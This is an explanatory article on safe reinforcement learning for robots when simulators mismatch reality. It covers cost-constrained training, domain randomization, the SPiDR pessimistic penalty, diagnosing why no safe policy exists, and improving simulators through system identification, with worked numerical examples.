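# When a simulator yields no safe policy: improving the simulator or learning safely on the real system

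## Training in a simulator for a system with safety limits

Engineers often develop controllers for robots, vehicles and other machines in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine would respond to each command. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. The finished controller then runs on the real machine. Because the simulator only approximates that machine, a controller that stays within a safety limit in simulation may exceed it in reality. Sometimes nobody can show that any controller from the simulator would stay within the limit on the real machine.

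*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a small remote-controlled race car that has to reach a goal in a rectangular arena with three obstacles. The controller sets the steering and throttle at every step. All the controllers were trained in simulation, some with domain randomization, a standard precaution that varies the physical properties of the simulated car during training. In simulation, these controllers kept the harm from collisions and from leaving the arena below the limit. On the real car, over five trials each, they exceeded the limit and often overshot the goal. A second group of controllers, trained with an added penalty for uncertainty about the simulator, drove more slowly, stayed within the limit and did better at the task. Five trials give only a rough estimate of an average, but the difference between simulation and reality was large.

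### The task and its limit

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from what the system observes. The *dynamics* describe how the next state depends on the current state and action. They are usually probabilistic, because the same throttle setting does not always move a car the same distance.

At each step the system receives a *reward*, which measures progress on the task, and a *cost*, which measures harm. The race car's reward is the distance it gains towards the goal, plus a bonus for being close to the goal, minus small penalties for large or abrupt commands. The car incurs a cost equal to its kinetic energy when it is inside the radius of an obstacle, so faster crashes count for more, and a cost of 1 per step when it is outside the arena.

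The reward and the cost each add up over a run with *discounting*, which multiplies the value at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of one that happens now. Discounting keeps the total finite when a run has no fixed end, but it also gives little weight to harm that happens late in the run.

These parts together form a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the standard model of such a task. The problem is to find a policy π that will

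maximise J_p(π) subject to C_p(π) ≤ d.

J_p(π) and C_p(π) are the expected discounted reward and cost of policy π under the dynamics p, and d is the cost limit. The subscript is needed because the same policy has different expected costs in the simulator and on the real car. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) explains that reward and cost are kept separate so that a policy cannot achieve a high score through harmful behaviour.

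A limit on expected cost is weaker than a rule that no run may ever do serious harm. Suppose that the limit is 5:

- A policy with a cost of 5 in every run meets the limit.
- A policy with a cost of 0 in 99 runs out of 100, and of 500 in the remaining one, also meets it.

Limiting the average cost does limit how often serious harm can occur. Costs are never negative, so with an average of 5, at most 1% of runs can cost 500 or more. If that is too many, the designer has to lower the limit or use a different kind of constraint, such as requiring the cost of a run to stay within the limit with high probability. On a simulated pole-balancing task, As and colleagues tried a training method with this kind of constraint, which they note is in principle more conservative than a limit on the average. The method still broke the limit when the test dynamics differed from those used in training, so a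 stricter constraint does not make up for a wrong simulator.

### Why engineers train in simulation

Reinforcement learning improves a policy partly through failure. A simulated car can hit an obstacle thousands of times without damaging anything, but a real car that crashes may need repairs and has to be returned to the start by hand. In a simulator, engineers can also stage rare and dangerous situations on demand and repeat them exactly.

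The other reason to train in a simulator is speed. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. With a single graphics card, As and colleagues could train a policy on 200 million simulated steps in under an hour. A real robot taking 50 steps a second would have to run nonstop for about 46 days to complete as many.

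Most of the worked examples involve robots, but As and colleagues also mention driving and healthcare, where researchers have used reinforcement learning to control blood glucose. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to software agents built on large general-purpose AI models. Such an agent may train on tidy benchmarks and then have to use tools that time out or return partial data. In one test the paper cites, GPT-5's error rate in calling software tools rose from 13.5% for requests in English to 28.5% for requests in Chinese. The paper is about reliability, however, and does not set a cost limit.

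### What the simulator gets wrong

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between the simulator's dynamics and those of the real system. Part of the gap comes from wrong parameters, because mass, friction and motor strength are hard to measure exactly and some change as parts wear or warm up.

Another part of the mismatch between the simulator and the real system comes from physics that the simulator leaves out. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site, the robots' approach and grasp look correct, but the pulls stall. The real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. Changing the simulated drawer's friction or mass would not add them.

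The race car's training simulator has a gap of this sort, because it uses a simple car model that ignores the forces between tyre and ground. As and colleagues tested policies in a second simulator that included tyre forces and a detailed motor model. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization exceeded the limit there too. Leaving physics out of the training simulator can therefore be enough to make a policy exceed a limit, although the test does not establish how much of the excess on the real car came from the tyres.

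Even a simulator with a perfect model of the car's mechanics can get delays and sensor noise wrong. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque at once, but a real motor lags behind the command, and its drive electronics add further delay. Many simulators also give every sensor the same simple random noise, whereas real noise varies with temperature, lighting and motion.

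Training can make a simulator's errors more harmful, because it reinforces whatever behavior raises the score, and exploiting an error may raise it. A policy may come to score highest where the simulator is least accurate, for example by relying on simulated objects that pass slightly through each other or on surfaces that stick when they should slide.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish between how much a simulator differs from the real system and how much a given policy's performance differs between the two. They point out that a robust policy can transfer well from an imperfect simulator. With a safety limit, the direction of the simulator's error also matters. Underestimating the quantity being limited is dangerous because a policy that meets the limit in simulation may exceed it on the real system, whereas an overestimate leaves a safety margin.

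### Domain randomization

Engineers who do not know the exact friction or motor strength can train on many values of each. In domain randomization they choose a range for every uncertain parameter, draw many simulators from those ranges and train one policy on all of them. With ξ for one set of parameter values, the constrained version of the problem is to

maximise the average of J_ξ(π) over ξ, subject to the average of C_ξ(π) over ξ being at most d.

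Randomization has a strong record. Aljalbout and colleagues list dexterous robot hands, four-legged walking and drone racing at the level of human champions among its results. But it doesn't guarantee that a policy will stay within the cost limit on the real system. Suppose the limit is 5 and a policy has a cost of 2 in nine simulators and 20 in a tenth. The average cost is 3.8, so the policy meets the limit on average. If the real system behaves like the tenth simulator, the policy's cost there is four times the limit. The real system may also resemble none of the ten, since randomization varies only properties for which the simulator already has a parameter.

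Wider parameter ranges do not reliably solve this. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the throttle parameter's range in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policies still exceeded the limit under the test dynamics, though they accept that wider ranges may improve safety in some problems. *Physical AI* adds that very broad ranges tend to produce cautious policies that still fail in use.

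### Three meanings of "feasible"

A policy is *feasible* if its expected cost is within the limit. The word is incomplete until one says under which dynamics:

- A policy is feasible under the simulated dynamics if it keeps the limit in the simulator or, with domain randomization, on average over the simulators.
- A policy is feasible in the worst case if it keeps the limit under every dynamics in a stated set around the simulator. For a simulator that predicts the next state as μ₀(s, a), Wendl and colleagues take all dynamics whose predictions differ from μ₀(s, a) by at most a bound u(s, a), for every state s and action a.
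- A policy is feasible under the real dynamics if it keeps the limit on the real system. This is the property that matters, and nobody can compute it beforehand, because the real dynamics are not fully known.

Feasibility in the simulator does not imply feasibility on the real system or in the worst case. Worst-case feasibility implies feasibility on the real system, but only if the real dynamics lie inside the stated set.

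As and colleagues give a small example in which the meanings differ. A system first takes one of two actions, here called fast and slow. Either action may lead to an exposed state, where the system stays and receives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, or to a harmless state with no reward and no cost. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost of reaching the exposed state is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. Suppose the chance of reaching the exposed state is 60% for the fast action and 50% for the slow action in the simulator, but 70% and 60% on the real system. The worst case allows each simulated chance to be wrong by up to 10 percentage points.

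| Dynamics | Expected cost of the fast action | Expected cost of the slow action |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Worst case | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Real | 6.3 | 5.4 |

With the limit set at 5.4, training selects the fast action, which earns more reward than the slow one and just meets the limit in the simulator. On the real system, the fast action reaches 6.3 and breaks the limit. Domain randomization does not help, because every simulator in the example has the same error. The slow action is safe because it reaches only 5.4 on the real system, and a worst-case test would have selected it.

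With a limit of 5, the slow action is still feasible in the simulator, at 4.5, but no policy is feasible in the worst case, even one that chooses between the actions at random. Whether the real system has a safe policy now depends on the real chances, which cannot be determined from the simulator. If they equal the simulated ones, the slow action is safe and the worst-case test has wrongly rejected it. If they equal the ones in the table, every policy breaks the limit, so further learning cannot produce a safe one.

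### Slack, model uncertainty and pessimism

*Slack* is the cost limit minus a policy's expected cost, and it also depends on the dynamics. With the limit at 5.4, the fast action has no slack in the simulator and the slow action has 0.9. The real dynamics add 0.9 to the cost of each, so only the slow action stays within the limit.

How much slack a policy needs depends on how wrong the simulator might be. *Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about the dynamics that more data would reduce, unlike randomness in the system itself. An engineer can learn from repeated measurements that a car skids on a given bend in one run out of ten, but cannot predict which run it will be.

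*Pessimism* means counting this uncertainty against a policy when estimating its cost. One way is to estimate the cost under the worst dynamics still thought possible, as in the table. Those dynamics are often too hard to compute, so Wendl and colleagues add a penalty to the cost at each step, which is larger where the model is less certain. Under their assumptions, the penalised cost is at least as high as the worst-case cost, so a policy that stays within the safety limit with the penalty also stays within it in the worst case.

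Pessimism also rejects some safe policies. As and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained this way may avoid high-reward situations merely because the simulator's predictions about them are uncertain. If the uncertainty is large enough, or the safety limit low enough, no policy passes. Their safety guarantee relies on the assumption that at least one policy passes, and they name two remedies for when none do.

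When a simulator yields no safe policy, engineers have two options. They can measure the real system and correct the simulator's parameters or equations until it yields a safe policy. Or they can use *safe online learning*, in which the system learns from its own real runs and every policy it runs must stay within the safety limits with high probability. This requirement applies from the first run, so operators need a starting policy that they have reason to accept as safe.

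## Why no simulator-trained policy may be safe, and how to tell the causes apart

The slower, safer race-car policies came from SPiDR ("Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization"), a training method from As and colleagues. SPiDR bases its penalty on how much the randomized simulators disagree. The method comes with a proof that a policy stays within the limit on the real system if its penalized cost is within the limit, but the proof assumes that such a policy exists.

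### A bound on the real cost

The proof starts from a bound on how far simulators can underestimate a policy's cost, Lemma 4.1 in the paper. In simplified notation:

real cost of π ≤ average simulated cost of π + γL/(1 − γ) × average gap met by π.

The *gap* at a given state and action is the distance between the simulator's distribution of next states and the real one. The measure used by As and colleagues is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance you have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the real car always ends a step 10 cm to the left of where the simulator puts it, the gap is 10 cm. The average gap is taken over the simulators and over the states and actions that the policy visits in them, with early steps counting more.

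L is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the expected future cost changes from one state to another. With L = 1, two states one unit apart differ by at most 1 in expected future cost. The factor γ/(1 − γ) accounts for an error that recurs at every step, and equals 9 when γ = 0.9.

To prove the bound, one replaces the simulated dynamics with the real dynamics one step at a time. After each replacement, the run continues from a slightly different state, which changes the expected remaining cost by at most L times the gap. The discounted sum of these changes is the second term of the bound.

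In the earlier example with a fast and a slow action, the simulator understates the chance of reaching the exposed state by 10 percentage points, on the first step only. If the exposed and harmless states lie one unit apart, the gap on that step is 0.1. The future cost is 10 in the exposed state and 0 in the harmless one, so L = 10. The first step has weight 1 − γ = 0.1, so the average gap is 0.01. The bound therefore adds 9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.9, which is exactly how much each action's real cost exceeds its simulated cost. In most tasks the bound is looser, because errors at different steps partly cancel and L describes the steepest change anywhere.

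The proof limits the difference in both directions, so a policy's real cost is also at least its simulated cost minus the same term. This lower bound can sometimes show that a task has no safe policy.

### The penalised cost and the guarantee

SPiDR turns the bound into a training method by charging for the gap at every step. The penalised cost of an action is

c(s, a) + γL/(1 − γ) × the largest gap at (s, a) over all the simulators.

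Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average penalised cost at or below d. The largest gap is at least as big as the gap of any one simulator, so a policy's penalised cost is at least as high as its real cost. If the penalised cost is at most d, so is the real cost, which is the paper's safety guarantee (Theorem 4.2). The proof does not require the policy to earn the highest reward, so the guarantee holds for every policy that meets this cost limit.

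Computing L or the gap requires data from the real system, so SPiDR replaces them with a quantity that can be computed from simulation alone. At each step, one simulator moves the run forward, while n others, drawn at random, predict the next state from the same state and action. The variance of their predictions, summed over the components of the state, is the disagreement v(s, a). Training adds λv(s, a) to the cost, where the engineer chooses the weight λ. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to stay within the limit, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

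Disagreement is a stand-in for the gap. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gap is at most a constant times v plus some further terms. The proof assumes that the real dynamics are close to the average of the randomized ones, that the states lie in a bounded region, and that the predictions always have some spread. One of the further terms grows with the distance between the real dynamics and that average, and drawing more simulators does not reduce it. An error that all the simulators share causes no disagreement, so λ has to be large enough to cover it.

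The stand-in can also be too cautious. SPiDR compares single samples of the next state, so if the simulated dynamics are random, v includes that randomness. A policy is then penalised for noise that the simulators may be modelling correctly.

### A gap too large for any policy

Suppose that γ = 0.9, L = 1 and the limit is 2, and that the lowest simulated cost of any policy is 0.5. Assume for simplicity that every policy meets the same average gap. With a gap of 0.2, the bound for the best policy is

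0.5 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.3,

and nothing passes. The policy's real cost could still be anywhere from 0 to 2.3. With a gap of 0.15 the bound is 1.85 and the policy passes. The threshold is (2 − 0.5)/9 = 1/6, or about 0.167, so the engineer has to reduce the gap by about a sixth.

The result depends heavily on the discount. With γ = 0.99 and the other numbers unchanged, the factor rises from 9 to 99 and the largest tolerable gap falls to about 0.015. If late harm matters in a task, the simulator must be far more accurate, unless the limit grows with the task's length.

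In practice, the gap differs between policies. A slower policy with a simulated cost of 0.8 might have an average gap of only 0.1, which gives a bound of 1.7, so it would pass even though the policy with the lowest simulated cost fails. To find out whether any policy passes, an engineer should therefore minimise the penalised cost rather than the simulated cost.

In some tasks, a policy can hardly avoid uncertainty. In a simulated task where a moving cart swings a pole upright, As and colleagues mapped the disagreement and found that it generally grew with the force of the action. For every non-zero action they examined, it peaked near the upright position, where small errors grow quickly. The task requires the pole to be upright, so a heavy penalty falls on the states that the policy needs to reach.

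### Robust CMDPs and softer forms of pessimism

A *robust CMDP* uses no penalty and requires its solution to be feasible in the worst case. A policy's penalised cost can be higher than its true worst-case cost, so a robust CMDP may have a feasible policy where SPiDR finds none, without any new data. Robust CMDPs are computationally difficult because the dynamics that are worst for the cost may differ from those that are worst for the reward, and the algorithm has to search over dynamics and policies together. For this search, As and colleagues cite algorithms with proofs of safety, but consider them hard to scale.

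Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a softer criterion called RAMU. It gives extra weight to the possible dynamics under which the current policy has a high cost or a low reward. The earlier policy, for example, costs 2 in nine simulators and 20 in a tenth. Averaging its costs in the worst two simulators gives 11, which is between the overall average of 3.8 and the worst case of 20. RAMU applies such a weighting at each step rather than to whole runs, but the effect is similar. Queeney and Benosman prove that, for suitable weightings, their problem is equivalent to guarding against the worst *distribution* over dynamics in a set, which is a weaker requirement than guarding against the worst dynamics.

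Robust training can still produce unsafe policies. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compared RAMU with a method that guards against the worst-case dynamics. The worst-case method stayed within the safety limit in 87% of the test environments, and RAMU did so in 80%. RAMU earned slightly more reward.

### How SPiDR performed

On the real race car, As and colleagues tried penalty weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, again with five trials per policy. The lowest weight, 45, was enough to keep the car within the cost limit. They also tested a simpler precaution, training with a stricter cost limit and no penalty. Limits of 7.5 and 0 both lowered the cost on the real car, but not enough. A stricter limit amounts to applying the same penalty everywhere, so it makes the car cautious even where the simulators are accurate.

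The other real machine was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to walk forwards, sideways or in a turn on command. Every step on which any joint entered the outer 25% of its range counted as 1 towards the safety limit, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide. Each policy had ten trials, and all policies received the same sequences of commands. SPiDR stayed within the limit on the robot, while ordinary domain randomization stayed within it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the robot. Both lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and the robot, so SPiDR's penalty did not noticeably harm the walking. The pattern was the same with a second training algorithm.

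RAMU followed the commands in 12% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed all of its trials. The comparison is weak evidence about which form of pessimism is better. RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings and no domain randomization, which As and colleagues suspect is why it fell.

The SPiDR experiments also included six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The test environments differed from the training ones in ways training had not covered, such as the length of a walking robot's torso. SPiDR stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while domain randomization and training in one fixed simulator both exceeded it on all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from a standard robotics benchmark. In the race-car test with added tyre forces, only SPiDR stayed within the limit.

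An independent test by Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, was less favourable to SPiDR. They compared it with their own method, in which the policy adapts to its surroundings while it runs. In one task, PointGoal2, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards. They used 64 new environments and a cost limit of 10.

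| Training method | Average reward | Average cost (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 |
| Domain randomization | 83.2 | 35.9 |
| Training against disturbed observations | 12.9 | 24.1 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 |
| Adaptive policy | 49.6 | 8.9 |

SPiDR also stayed within the cost limit on PointGoal2 in the original paper, where it was one of six tasks on which SPiDR did so. The new test used different environments and a different learning algorithm, and the cost exceeded the limit by 1.2, which is less than the reported spread of 1.65. SPiDR still reduced the cost by more than two thirds compared with domain randomization. Its guarantee depends on the penalty being large enough for the environment, which engineers cannot verify from the simulators alone.

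In the original experiments, SPiDR always found a policy that met its training limit. These experiments therefore provide evidence for tasks where the feasibility assumption holds, but As and colleagues did not test what to do when it fails.

### Four causes and how to separate them

Any of four problems can leave an engineer without a safe policy. The table gives an invented example of each, with a limit of 2 and the same γ and L as before. The penalised cost is the simulated cost plus 9 times the gap the engineer assumes.

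| Cause | Lowest simulated cost found | Assumed gap | Lowest penalised cost found | The real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy is safe | 4.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | Every policy costs at least 2.2 |
| Pessimism rejects every safe policy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | The best policy costs 0.8 |
| The simulator is too optimistic | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | The selected policy costs 2.6 |
| The trained set is too small | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | A policy outside the set costs 0.6 |

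The easiest check, which needs no real data, is to drop the reward and train a policy only to minimise the penalised cost. If that policy's penalised cost is within the limit, a feasible policy exists and the original training failed to find it. If it is above the limit, the engineer can repeat the check without the penalty to see how much of the excess the penalty causes.

**The trained set is too small.** Training can only return policies that the chosen neural network can represent and the algorithm can find. When this is the problem, the cost typically settles above the limit in simulation, perhaps at different levels in different training runs. For example, when As and colleagues set the training limit to 0 for the race car, their algorithm failed to find a policy that met it. They note that such algorithms often struggle with a limit of zero, so the failure does not prove that no such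 policy existed. Besides minimising cost alone, an engineer can try a larger network, another algorithm or a cautious hand-written controller in the same simulators. If any of these meets the limit, more real data was not needed.

**No policy is safe on the real system.** A loaded truck may need more road to stop than it has left, whatever the driver does. The sign of this cause is that the minimum cost exceeds the limit even without the penalty. Training gives only an upper estimate of that minimum, since a better algorithm might find a lower cost. For a task with few states, dynamic programming, which works backwards from future costs, can compute the exact minimum. The engineer then subtracts the gap term. In the table, this gives 4 − 9 × 0.2 = 2.2, so no policy can keep the limit of 2 if the gap is at most 0.2. A more accurate simulator would only confirm this, and online learning could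 not find a safe policy. The remedies are to change the machine, the task or the limit.

Engineers can often rule this cause out by finding a way to do nothing safely. A race car parked inside the arena and clear of the obstacles incurs no safety cost. Doing nothing isn't a safe option for a drone in the air or a patient whose blood glucose keeps changing. A policy can also be safe without doing the task. Han and Feng observed that an agent trained with SPiDR may stop completely to avoid safety costs. Engineers who say they have no safe policy may mean they have none that also does the task, in which case they should test for a minimum reward as well.

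**Pessimism rejects every safe policy.** In this case, the minimum cost is within the limit until the penalty is added. Only real measurements can settle whether the rejected policies are safe. The engineer can send the machine commands already accepted as safe and compare the resulting motion with the predictions. In the example, the policy would be accepted if the measured gap were below 1/6. The engineer can instead estimate the new policy's cost from runs of a policy already accepted as safe, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Improving the simulator and safe online learning both suit this cause, because both can supply the missing information about the real system.

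**The simulator is too optimistic.** A policy passes in training, and the problem appears only when its real cost exceeds the limit, as happened with domain randomization on both real machines. The test is to compare the policy's real cost with its penalised cost in simulation. If the real cost is reliably higher, the penalty is too small, though a few runs may not be enough to tell when the cost varies between runs. In a similar comparison by As and colleagues on their six simulated tasks, the penalty exceeded the error in the cost on every task, but by almost nothing for a walking humanoid. The remedy is a better simulator or a larger penalty, but a larger penalty may be so pessimistic that no policy passes.

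### Are there only two remedies?

According to As and colleagues, if no policy is feasible, one can recover a solution "only by improving the simulator or with safe online learning". This is too strong as a general statement, because a more thorough search of the policies may be enough, as the example of the too-small trained set shows, and there are other remedies.

The easiest way to restore feasibility is to lower the penalty. In the worked example, cutting the factor from 9 to 7 reduces the penalised cost from 2.3 to 0.5 + 7 × 0.2 = 1.9, and a policy passes. But the real system has not changed, so the policy's real cost may still be as high as 2.3. Lowering the penalty therefore doesn't restore the guarantee unless the engineer has separate evidence that the original penalty was larger than necessary.

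In their own experiments, As and colleagues do lower the penalty, but they start with a policy that passes. They run the policy trained with the largest weight in a plausible range on the real machine, then reduce the weight until the real cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe if the initial weight is large enough. Each later policy is new, so the theorem covers it only if the smaller penalty still exceeds the gap. The procedure is therefore an informal kind of online learning. It doesn't help an engineer who finds no policy that passes at the initial weight, because even the first real run would lack a guarantee.

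Policies with memory are a better candidate. Imagine two cars, one that pulls to the left and one that pulls to the right. At each step, the wrong steering correction has a cost of 1 and the right one has a cost of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the limit on total discounted cost is 2. A policy that sees only the current state must act the same way in both cars, so its total averages 5 across them, however it mixes its actions. A policy that remembers the effect of its first correction makes at most one mistake and averages 0.5. More generally, Han and Feng point out that if the safe action in a state differs between environments, no fixed response to that state is safe in all of them.

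In their method, a neural network infers the kind of environment from recent steps, and the policy uses that estimate to choose its actions. The policy starts cautiously, judging actions by their worse possible outcomes, and relaxes as the estimate improves. The safety result holds only if the real system lies within the range of the training simulators. All the training takes place in simulation, but the method is close to online learning because it gathers its information on the real system.

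In the SPiDR paper, As and colleagues accept that policies with memory are the more complete class under domain randomization, and state that their results extend to them. But SPiDR's penalty depends only on the current state and action, so a policy that has worked out which car it is driving would still be penalized for disagreement between the simulators. To get the full benefit of memory, training would have to shrink the penalty as experience rules out some of the simulators.

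Engineers can also change the machine so that it behaves more like the simulator. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, studied a simulated drone whose policy trained in a simplified model. In that model the drone takes on any commanded tilt at once. In the full model, a separate low-level controller has to bring the drone to the commanded tilt, and it lags behind. The chance of staying in the safe region for the whole run is at least

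1 − δ − M(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

δ is the chance of failure allowed in training, M describes how strongly the drone's motion depends on its tilt, e₀ is the initial tilt error, and D bounds the total change in the commanded tilt. α and β describe the controller. A smaller α means that errors die out faster, and a smaller β means that new commands cause smaller errors.

The drone had to fly to a goal on the very edge of its safe region. Rabiei and colleagues kept the policy the same and varied the controller's settings, testing each from 100 starting conditions. The drone left the safe region only with slow, weakly damped controllers. Retuning the controller therefore restored safety without a better simulator or further learning. Engineers can also use the formula to compensate for tracking errors in training. If these errors can add 3 percentage points to the chance of failure and the engineer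 accepts 5% in total, training should allow 2%. The results come from simulation and concern one source of error, so they do not show that retuning would close every gap.

Engineers can also change the task or the limit. A lower top speed makes the race car's collisions less harmful and may keep the car in conditions that the simulators predict well. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.3 would make the policy in the worked example pass, and the guarantee would then hold for the new limit. That is reasonable if the old limit included a generous margin, but if 2 was the most harm anyone could accept, the policy remains unacceptable. If the machine, the task and the limit are all fixed, and engineers have already searched thoroughly for a policy, they need to know more about the real system. In that case, the claim of As and colleagues is close to correct.

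## The case for improving the simulator

When engineers need to know more about a real system, they can add what they learn to the simulator and train the policy again. Supporters give three reasons for this approach.

Failures in simulation hurt nobody. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, describe a family of methods that improve a policy with real data but keep risky exploration in the simulator. They also argue that robust training is not enough, because a safety guarantee holds only for the model and disturbances its designers assumed. They give the example of a wheeled robot with a broken axle, a fault that can invalidate the guarantee if nobody modelled it.

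A better simulator can also serve many policies and tasks. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) estimated the physical parameters of a four-legged robot, then used them to train policies for four tasks. Real runs that show one policy is safe may reveal much less about the safety of another.

Third, a smaller gap directly shrinks the pessimistic penalty. In the earlier example, the best policy had a simulated cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, for a total of 2.3, which is above the limit of 2. If better measurements cut the gap to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.9 and the total to 1.4, so the policy passes at 0.6 below the limit.

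These benefits apply to two of the four causes of infeasibility. Narrower parameter ranges help when pessimism makes every safe policy look unsafe, and modeling missing physics helps when the simulator is too optimistic. Neither helps when no safe policy exists, or when one exists but training didn't find it.

### Fitting the simulator's parameters

*System identification* means estimating a simulator's physical parameters from measurements of the real system. For a robot, it usually works like this:

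1. The robot makes some movements while sensors record its states and the commands it receives.
2. The engineer puts the simulated robot in one of the recorded states and replays the same commands.
3. The simulated robot drifts away from the recording, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference.
4. The policy trains again in the corrected simulator.

Sobanbabu and colleagues did this for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. With θ for the set of parameters, their algorithm minimises

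the sum of ‖recorded state − simulated state under θ‖² + a penalty for moving θ away from its starting value.

Here θ contains the mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia of the robot's body, and the torque limits of its motors. The sum runs over short clips of random length, up to 2 seconds. Errors that build up slowly don't show up in very short clips, but in long clips the simulated robot becomes unstable because nothing corrects its course. The algorithm draws a batch of candidate values for θ, simulates them all in parallel and draws the next batch closer to those that fit best. It needs no derivatives, which suits legged robots because the forces change abruptly when a foot hits the ground.

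This method gives a *point estimate*, a single best value for each parameter. Pessimism also requires knowing how wrong that value could be. A *posterior* provides this, because it is a probability distribution over the parameters given the data. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ),

where p(θ) describes what the engineer believed before seeing the data.

Most simulators can generate a run for a given θ but cannot compute that run's probability, p(data | θ). BayesSim, which Fabio Ramos, Rafael Possas and Dieter Fox introduced in 2019, does not need this probability. It simulates runs for many values of θ, trains a model to predict a distribution over θ from a run, and applies the model to a real run. SimOpt, which Yevgen Chebotar and colleagues published in the same year, alternates between training a policy, running it on the robot and shifting the randomization ranges until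 simulated runs resemble the real ones. According to Yu and Liu, existing estimators of this kind target only a handful of parameters. Their method estimated up to 39, for a simulated humanoid.

A posterior can restore feasibility. For example, an engineer may know only that a friction coefficient lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and set the simulator to 0.6. If every error of 0.1 in friction moves the next state by 0.1 units, the gap between the simulated and real next states may be as large as 0.2, and no policy meets the limit. Measurements then narrow the range to 0.45–0.65. With the simulator at the new midpoint, 0.55, the gap is at most 0.1. Even if the lower friction raises the best policy's simulated cost from 0.5 to 0.9, its penalised cost is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is within the limit.

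The penalty used by As and colleagues depends on the variance of the simulators' predictions. Halving the range of a parameter roughly halves the largest possible error but divides the variance by four, so an engineer would have to double the penalty weight to keep covering the error. Otherwise the policy might pass only because the penalty had become too small.

Fitting can make a simulator worse if its equations have the wrong form. Sobanbabu and colleagues compared several motor models on two jumping tasks. Multiplying every commanded torque by a fitted constant increased the errors on the real robot by 30% and 54%, compared with no motor correction. Real motors follow small torque commands well but fall short of large ones. A curve that levels off for large commands, with a separate limit for each type of joint, reduced the errors by 45% and 24%.

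With enough data, the posterior can become narrow even if no value of θ reproduces the real system, because it only gives the relative probability of values that the simulator allows. The penalty then shrinks although the gap between the simulator and the real system remains. An engineer should therefore test the fitted simulator on recordings not used for fitting. If the errors there are larger than the posterior predicts, the simulator probably lacks some physics.

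### Choosing informative experiments

Some movements reveal more about a parameter than others. A robot that stands still reveals little about the strength of its motors, however long the recording. *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) chooses experiments by their *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the data depend on the parameters compared with the noise. The method explores the real system, fits the simulator, and then trains the task policy in the fitted simulator.

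For a single parameter, an unbiased estimate from T independent measurements satisfies

expected squared error ≥ 1/(T × I),

where I is the Fisher information in one measurement. Suppose an engineer pushes a cart of mass m with force F and measures its acceleration, F/m, with noise of standard deviation σ. Then I = F²/(σ²m⁴). For a 1 kg cart, a force of 1 N and noise of 0.5 m/s², 100 measurements can determine the mass to within about 0.05 kg. With a force of 2 N they can determine it to within 0.025 kg, which would take 400 measurements at the lower force.

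Sobanbabu and colleagues applied this idea in a second stage of their method, called SPI-Active. They used an existing walking policy that accepts commands for speed and gait, because a new policy trained for exploration can move erratically. They searched in simulation, using the parameters from the first stage, for the sequence of commands with the most Fisher information. They then ran those commands on the real robot and fitted the parameters again.

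The real Go2 carried a 4.7 kg load, about a third of its weight. The table gives its errors on the four tasks, divided by those of a policy from the uncorrected simulator. That simulator included the load and moderate randomization.

| Task on the real robot | Wider randomization | Fit to ordinary movements | Fit to informative movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping forward | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
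| Jumping with a turn | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following commands for body tilt | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The first-stage data came from hand-designed movements and existing policies. Wider randomization worsened performance on three of the four tasks, so the robot benefited more from accurate parameters than from broad ranges. For body tilt, ordinary movements hardly helped, probably because they contained too little tilting. In the forward-jump task, the informative commands also led to a smaller error than random ones, which suggests that the choice of movements mattered, not just the extra data.

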